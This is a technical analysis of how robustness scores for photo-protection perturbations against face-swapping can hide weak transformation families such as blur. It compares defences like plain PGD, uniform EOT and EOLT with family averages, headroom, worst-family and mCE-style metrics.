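A filtering test could explain the asymmetry between noise and blur. It removes everything above 0.1 cycles per pixel from a noise-trained perturbation, scales the remainder back up to the size limit and blurs the protected photograph. If the filtered perturbation protects nearly as well as a blur-trained one, the fine detail was the problem. If not, blur training also finds broad patterns that noise training misses.

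Researchers could use Mintun and colleagues' distance measure to compare fog noise with real fog. A large distance would favour similarity of appearance over similarity of frequencies as the explanation. If the distance were small, both explanations would have predicted a gain, but accuracy fell by 28 points.

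## How an overall score hides a weak family

An overall score combines families of image changes that behave very differently. Yao and colleagues report both the family averages and the overall score for their face-swapping experiments, so we can work out what the overall score hides. It is the mean over 30 transformations: six kinds of noise, five colour-space changes, four blurs, seven stylisations, three kinds of compression and five geometric changes. The calculations below use the 1,000 pairs of faces used to train EOLT's sampling network. Lower identity similarity means better protection.

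### Where uniform EOT's gain comes from

Plain PGD has an overall score of 0.364 and uniform EOT has 0.328. Each family contributes to the difference according to how much its average changed and how many transformations it has:

$$0.364 - 0.328 \approx \sum_f \frac{n_f}{30}\left(m_f^{\text{PGD}} - m_f^{\text{EOT}}\right)$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of transformations in family $f$, and $m_f$ is its average score. For blur, the contribution is 4/30 × (0.526 − 0.304), or about 0.030. The table gives the same calculation for every family, and for the step from uniform EOT to EOLT. Positive numbers are improvements.

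| Family | Transformations | Plain PGD to uniform EOT | Uniform EOT to EOLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6 | −0.001 | 0.021 |
| Colour-space | 5 | −0.006 | 0.018 |
| Blur | 4 | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| Stylisation | 7 | −0.003 | 0.024 |
| Compression | 3 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Geometric | 5 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| All | 30 | 0.036 | 0.086 |

Four transformations account for 83% of uniform EOT's net gain. Geometric changes add another 31% and compression 13%, while losses on noise, colour and stylisation subtract 27%.

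The three families that got worse contain 18 of the 30 transformations. Without the four blurs, uniform EOT would score 0.332 and plain PGD 0.339, a difference that hardly justifies the extra computation. The overall score also excludes unaltered photographs, which uniform EOT protects much less well than plain PGD does.

EOLT's gain over uniform EOT is spread much more evenly across the families than uniform EOT's gain over plain PGD, which comes mostly from blur. Every family improves under EOLT, and none supplies more than 28% of the total gain. Someone protecting a photograph can therefore expect some benefit from EOLT whichever family of transformation is applied to it.

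### The better average can have the worse weak family

Plain PGD has a better mean score than DF-RAP, the defence trained on imitated compression (0.364 against 0.373, where lower is better). On blur, the worst family for both, DF-RAP does better, scoring 0.490 against 0.526 for plain PGD. The same reversal appears on the second set of 1,000 pairs, so it probably isn't due to sampling chance.

Neither DF-RAP nor plain PGD is a good choice when blurring is expected. An unprotected photograph scores 0.551 after a blur. DF-RAP lowers that score by 0.061 and plain PGD lowers it by 0.025.

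Plain PGD has the best mean score because blurs make up only 13% of the collection. If their share rose above about 30%, with the other families in their present proportions, DF-RAP would have the best mean. The 13% reflects how many blur filters the collection contains, not how often people blur photographs.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images in 133 settings, each combining a type of image change with a strength. On one of its two question sets, Molmo2-8B loses about 2.1 points of accuracy on average and InternVL3.5-4B about 3.5, but in their worst settings Molmo2-8B loses more, 33.9 points against 30.5. A 33.9-point loss in one of 133 settings moves the average by only a quarter of a point, so it is easy to miss.

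A loss is especially hard to notice in a small family. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang trained ImageNet classifiers on one type of image change at a time and tested them on 24. Training on a blur raised accuracy on the other blurs by eight points on average, but lowered it by six points on the photometric group (brightness and contrast). That group has only two of the 24 tests, so the loss lowers the overall average by half a point.

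They also trained one classifier on all 24 changes. Average accuracy rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, but the gains by group ranged from 21.0 points for geometric changes to 38.1 for noise. Adding these gains to the starting scores gives about 42% on geometric changes and 57% on blur. This calculation assumes that the starting scores for the two datasets are swapped in the paper's text, since they average to 21.4% only when switched back.

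### Headroom

A family's raw score depends partly on how much the image change disturbs the face swap by itself. To allow for this, the protected score $m_f$ can be compared with the undefended score $u_f$:

$$h_f = \frac{u_f - m_f}{u_f}$$

This is the share of the available headroom that the defence has used, if a perfect defence would bring identity similarity down to zero.

| Family | Undefended score | Plain PGD (%) | DF-RAP (%) | Uniform EOT (%) | EOLT (%) |
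|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.503 | 29 | 23 | 27 | 48 |
| Colour-space | 0.513 | 39 | 33 | 32 | 53 |
| Blur | 0.551 | 5 | 11 | 45 | 56 |
| Stylisation | 0.485 | 37 | 34 | 35 | 56 |
| Compression | 0.498 | 25 | 29 | 34 | 52 |
| Geometric | 0.441 | 17 | 16 | 32 | 41 |

EOLT removes about 56% of the undefended similarity under blur and 41% under geometric changes. Its raw scores for noise and geometric changes are almost identical, at 0.260 and 0.261, but it removes a larger share under noise because the undefended similarity is higher there.

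The correction matters even more for uniform EOT. It gets its best raw score, 0.299, on geometric changes, but unprotected photographs also score lowest there. Measured by the share removed, it performs the same on geometric and colour-space changes, and worse only on noise.

Zero may be an unrealistic target, since EOLT leaves a similarity of 0.180 even on an unaltered photograph. If no defence could get below 0.180, EOLT would have achieved 83% of the possible reduction on blur and 69% on geometric changes. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed minimum, but geometric changes remain EOLT's weakest family.

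### The upside-down photograph

One of the five geometric changes is a vertical flip, which defeats the face swapper on its own and gives an identity similarity of about 0.07. Yao and colleagues advise ignoring this case when looking for broader trends, but they still include it in their geometric average and overall score.

Taking it out requires an assumption, namely that the protected photograph also scores 0.07 after the flip. For EOLT, the average of the other four geometric changes is then

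$$\frac{5 \times 0.261 - 0.07}{4} \approx 0.31$$

The next table applies the same estimate to all the defences.

| Defence | Geometric score, all five changes | Estimate without the vertical flip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.441 | 0.53 |
| Plain PGD | 0.366 | 0.44 |
| DF-RAP | 0.371 | 0.45 |
| Uniform EOT | 0.299 | 0.36 |
| EOLT | 0.261 | 0.31 |

If the flipped, protected photograph scored 0 instead of 0.07, EOLT's estimate would be 0.33, so the assumption doesn't matter much.

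Without a defence, the estimate of 0.53 is close to the 0.540 for an unaltered photograph, so the other four geometric changes hardly disturb the swap on average. The family's low undefended score comes almost entirely from the flip. Excluding the flip also makes geometric changes clearly EOLT's worst family, when previously they were level with noise.

Comparisons between defences change much less. EOLT's lead over uniform EOT on geometric changes rises from 12.7% to about 13.3%, and the share of undefended similarity it removes rises from 41% to 42%. The flip is therefore only a small part of why EOLT gains least on this family. Solarising has a similar but milder effect, so the stylisation scores are probably a little too favourable as well.

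The flip has the opposite effect on the question-answering models of Saxena and colleagues. On one question set, it lowers accuracy more than 39 of the 42 other image changes do at their highest strength. This drop counts as a failure because the user still wants an answer about the picture, whereas in face protection the defence succeeds when the software fails.

### Equal labels, unequal severity

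Family scores also depend on how strong the researchers made each change. Gulshad, Sosnovik and Smeulders (2021), in *Wiggling Weights to Improve the Robustness of Classifiers*, adjusted seven perturbations until each lowered the accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 classifier by about 10%. The mean squared pixel error at that point varied about 30,000-fold: 0.02 for an adversarial perturbation, 12 for Gaussian noise, 18 for blur, 54 for elastic warping, 200 for blocking out part of the image, 270 for a saturation change and 603 for a wave distortion.

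Matching families by pixel error would therefore make some tests far harder than others. Matching them by eye isn't reliable either. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, a strong reduction in brightness lowers the score by 1.6 points, while a mild glass blur lowers it by 8.1.

Some recent benchmarks partly address this problem. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, assigns each kind of damage a measurable property that must change steadily with severity. Eight of its nine kinds pass this check directly. The check shows that level 3 is stronger than level 2 for the same kind of damage, but it doesn't make level 3 darkness comparable to level 3 of any other kind of damage.

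*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) reports average losses across 23 video question-answering models, ranging from 4.4 points for bit errors to 20.1 for an obstructing sheet of glass. It warns that this ranking reflects its own settings and source videos, not how hard each kind of damage is in general. The same caution applies to the face-swapping families. Unprotected photographs score 0.551 after a blur, slightly more than without one, so a forger could probably blur harder before the swap got worse, whereas the noise settings already lower the score to 0.503.

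Gulshad and colleagues adjust the strength of every change so that each causes the same loss. This makes the comparison fairer but requires a reference model, and changes that harm that model equally may not harm another classifier equally. A flip also has no strength to adjust, and the matched strength of other changes may never occur in practice.

For protected photographs, it also matters which loss researchers match. They could choose strengths that do equal damage to an unprotected swap, which would reflect how much each change degrades the forger's result. Or they could choose strengths that remove the same share of plain PGD's effect, which would show which families another defence handles unusually well but hide how weak plain PGD is against blur.

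### Equal weights and worst-family scores

The simplest change to the overall score is to average within each family first, then across the six families. The table shows the four defences' results under this and other summaries.

| Summary | Plain PGD | DF-RAP | Uniform EOT | EOLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 30 transformations | 0.364 | 0.373 | 0.328 | 0.242 |
| Mean of six families | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.327 | 0.244 |
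| Worst family | 0.526 (blur) | 0.490 (blur) | 0.365 (noise) | 0.261 (geometric) |
| Share of undefended similarity removed, mean of families | 25% | 24% | 34% | 51% |
| The same share, worst family | 5% (blur) | 11% (blur) | 27% (noise) | 41% (geometric) |

EOLT comes first and uniform EOT second by every measure. The choice of summary only affects the order of the other two.

Equal weights for families hardly change the scores. They prevent a long list of stylisations from dominating the result, but a single compression method then counts more than twice as much as a single stylisation. The result also depends on how the researchers define the families. Splitting noise into additive noise and salt-and-pepper noise would raise its total share of the weight from one-sixth to two-sevenths, even though the images would stay the same.

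A worst-family score reveals the weakness. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) use this kind of score in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* to test models that forecast from sensor readings. They divide the error under each of eight simulated faults by the error on clean data and report the largest ratio, so that a good average can't hide one severe failure. Ranking the models by mean ratio would have given the same best model on three of their four datasets.

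On the fourth, road traffic, the model with the lowest average error ratio had an average of 1.07 and a worst ratio of 1.28. Another model had a slightly higher average, 1.08, but its worst ratio was 1.18. The difference is small, but it would matter to someone who needs the forecast most when a sensor fails.

An evaluation should name the worst family as well as give its score. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, found that the hardest family of image damage varied among its 26 models. Two models with the same worst score may therefore need different repairs.

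The main disadvantage of a worst-family score is that it ignores the other families, so a defence could improve in five families without changing the score. The worst family can also change from one set of photographs to another when several families are close. For EOLT, it is geometric on the first set (0.261, with noise at 0.260) and noise on the second (0.258, with geometric at 0.255).

Chance becomes a bigger problem when the maximum covers many small tests. On Saxena and colleagues' harder question set, two models have a worst loss of only 5.6 points, or about 30 of 532 questions. Picking the largest of 133 such losses tends to exaggerate the true worst case.

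Training can cause large variation too. Windmann and colleagues trained one type of model three times on air-quality data, with almost the same error on clean data each time. The worst ratios of the three versions were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The 3.46 seems to be a real weakness of that version, so an average shouldn't hide it, but it also shows that a single training run may be a poor guide to the method.

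Saxena and colleagues also report how often a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, a measure that is less sensitive to one extreme result. On the easier question set, InternVL3.5-4B loses that much in 13 of 133 settings and Qwen3-VL-4B in five. However, the threshold is arbitrary, and the measure treats a loss just above it the same as a collapse.

### Dividing by a reference model

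The mean corruption error (mCE) divides a network's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's. This keeps a corruption that is hard for every network from dominating the average, but it also changes how much each improvement counts. In an invented example, AlexNet misclassifies 50% of brightened images and 90% of noisy ones. A new network that lowers both error rates by five percentage points improves its brightness score by 10 points and its noise score by less than 6.

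A good mCE can also come simply from high accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

By this measure, robustness appeared to decline slightly from AlexNet to ResNet, even though the newer networks made far fewer errors overall.

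Neither version solves the problem of averaging. In *From Code to Field* (2025), a study of disease diagnosis from photographs of mango leaves, the Xception network has a better mCE than the ResNets. Yet its relative corruption error exceeds 130 on several types of noise, which means its errors rise over 30% more than those of the reference network, a ResNet-101.

*uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters, gives the same warning about mCE. Three networks that were each about 97.8% accurate on clean images scored 97.8%, 84.7% and 68.4% under the same Gaussian noise.

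The choice of reference can change which family looks weakest. EOLT's results are worst on geometric changes when divided by the undefended scores, but worst on colour-space changes when divided by plain PGD's scores, because plain PGD already does fairly well there. Windmann and colleagues had a similar problem with sensor faults, where scores relative to a fixed reference model agreed with a model's own worst fault in only a minority of cases.

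For protected photographs, the undefended score is probably the better reference because it corrects for image changes that disturb the swap by themselves. A comparison with plain PGD instead shows how much a new method adds.

### Training against the worst transformation

Better reporting doesn't improve the defence, but the min-max method of Wang and colleagues, which shifts weight to the worst-handled transformations, might. If the loss $F_i$ for each transformation stays fixed for a moment, the best weights are

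$$w_i = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{F_i - \bar F}{\gamma}$$

as long as none of them is negative. $K$ is the number of transformations and $\bar F$ the mean loss, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the weights closer to equal.

With identity similarity as the loss and $\gamma$ set to 1, plain PGD's family scores give blur 32% of the weight and stylisation 10%, compared with 13% and 23% in the overall score. The weights would change again as protection against blur improved. A vertical flip would get little weight because its similarity is already low.

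With a very small $\gamma$, all the weight goes to the worst transformation. Wang and colleagues note that this makes training unstable and helps less with the other transformations. The weights can also be used for diagnosis. When they attacked four digit classifiers with one perturbation, ordering the classifiers by final weight gave the same ranking as ordering them by accuracy under attack.

Min-max weighting can lower the average. In one experiment, a single perturbation had to fool a classifier on ten images at once. Min-max weighting raised the share of groups in which all ten images were fooled from 22.4% to 30.8%, but lowered the share of individual images fooled from 85.9% to 79.1%. A protector would have to decide whether a similar trade-off is worthwhile.

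Computation is another drawback. The standard version evaluates every transformation at every step, so 30 transformations and 150 PGD steps would need at least 4,500 face swaps per photograph. Sampling the transformations would reduce this number but make the weights noisier. Most of the optimisation could also go towards a transformation that no perturbation can survive. Limiting each weight, or measuring the loss against the achievable score, would help with this.

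### Chance and choice

Averages are appropriate when image changes happen by chance. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to ordinary damage as expected accuracy over a set of corruptions $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

The probability of drawing each transformation $c$ is meant to approximate how often it occurs in the real world. Equal weights for 30 transformations rarely approximate these frequencies well, and changing the weights can remove a defence's advantage.

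As an invented example, suppose half of all protected photographs undergo compression, 30% stay unaltered and 20% undergo a geometric change. Plain PGD would average 0.317 and uniform EOT 0.316, so uniform EOT's gain of 0.036 over plain PGD in the published score would almost disappear. EOLT would still lead clearly, at 0.227. A website that knows how it processes uploads could calculate its own average, though it would have to test each common sequence, such as resizing followed by compression, as a single change.

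An average is a poor measure when somebody chooses the image change in order to defeat the defence. The usual definition of adversarial robustness takes the worst case over small perturbations:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

For protected photographs, the equivalent is the worst result across the transformations a forger could use. The list should include only changes that leave a usable face swap, so it should exclude the vertical flip.

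Even a worst-family score can be too optimistic, because a forger need not use the same family on every photograph. If blur removes the protection from half of the photographs and cropping removes it from the other half, the worst-family score is 50%, but a forger who tries both can remove the protection from all of them.

Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks show how large the difference can be. The results below cover one classifier and six versions of each image: the original, two flips, a crop and two tone changes.

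| Measure of success | Equal weights, as in EOT (%) | Min-max weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the six versions | 87.3 | 88.6 |
| Hardest version | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| All six versions of the same image | 56.5 | 63.6 |

With equal weights, the average overstates the rate of success on all six versions at once by about 31 points, and the score for the hardest version overstates it by about 22. A study of face protection could report the same kind of combined rate by keeping the best swap for each photograph across all the transformations it tests.

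Most forgers won't try every transformation, but a few attempts are often enough. A forger who picks three of the 30 at random has a 36% chance of including at least one blur, and one who picks ten has an 82% chance. Plain PGD offers almost no protection after a blur, yet blur counts for only 13% of the overall score, however many attempts the forger makes.
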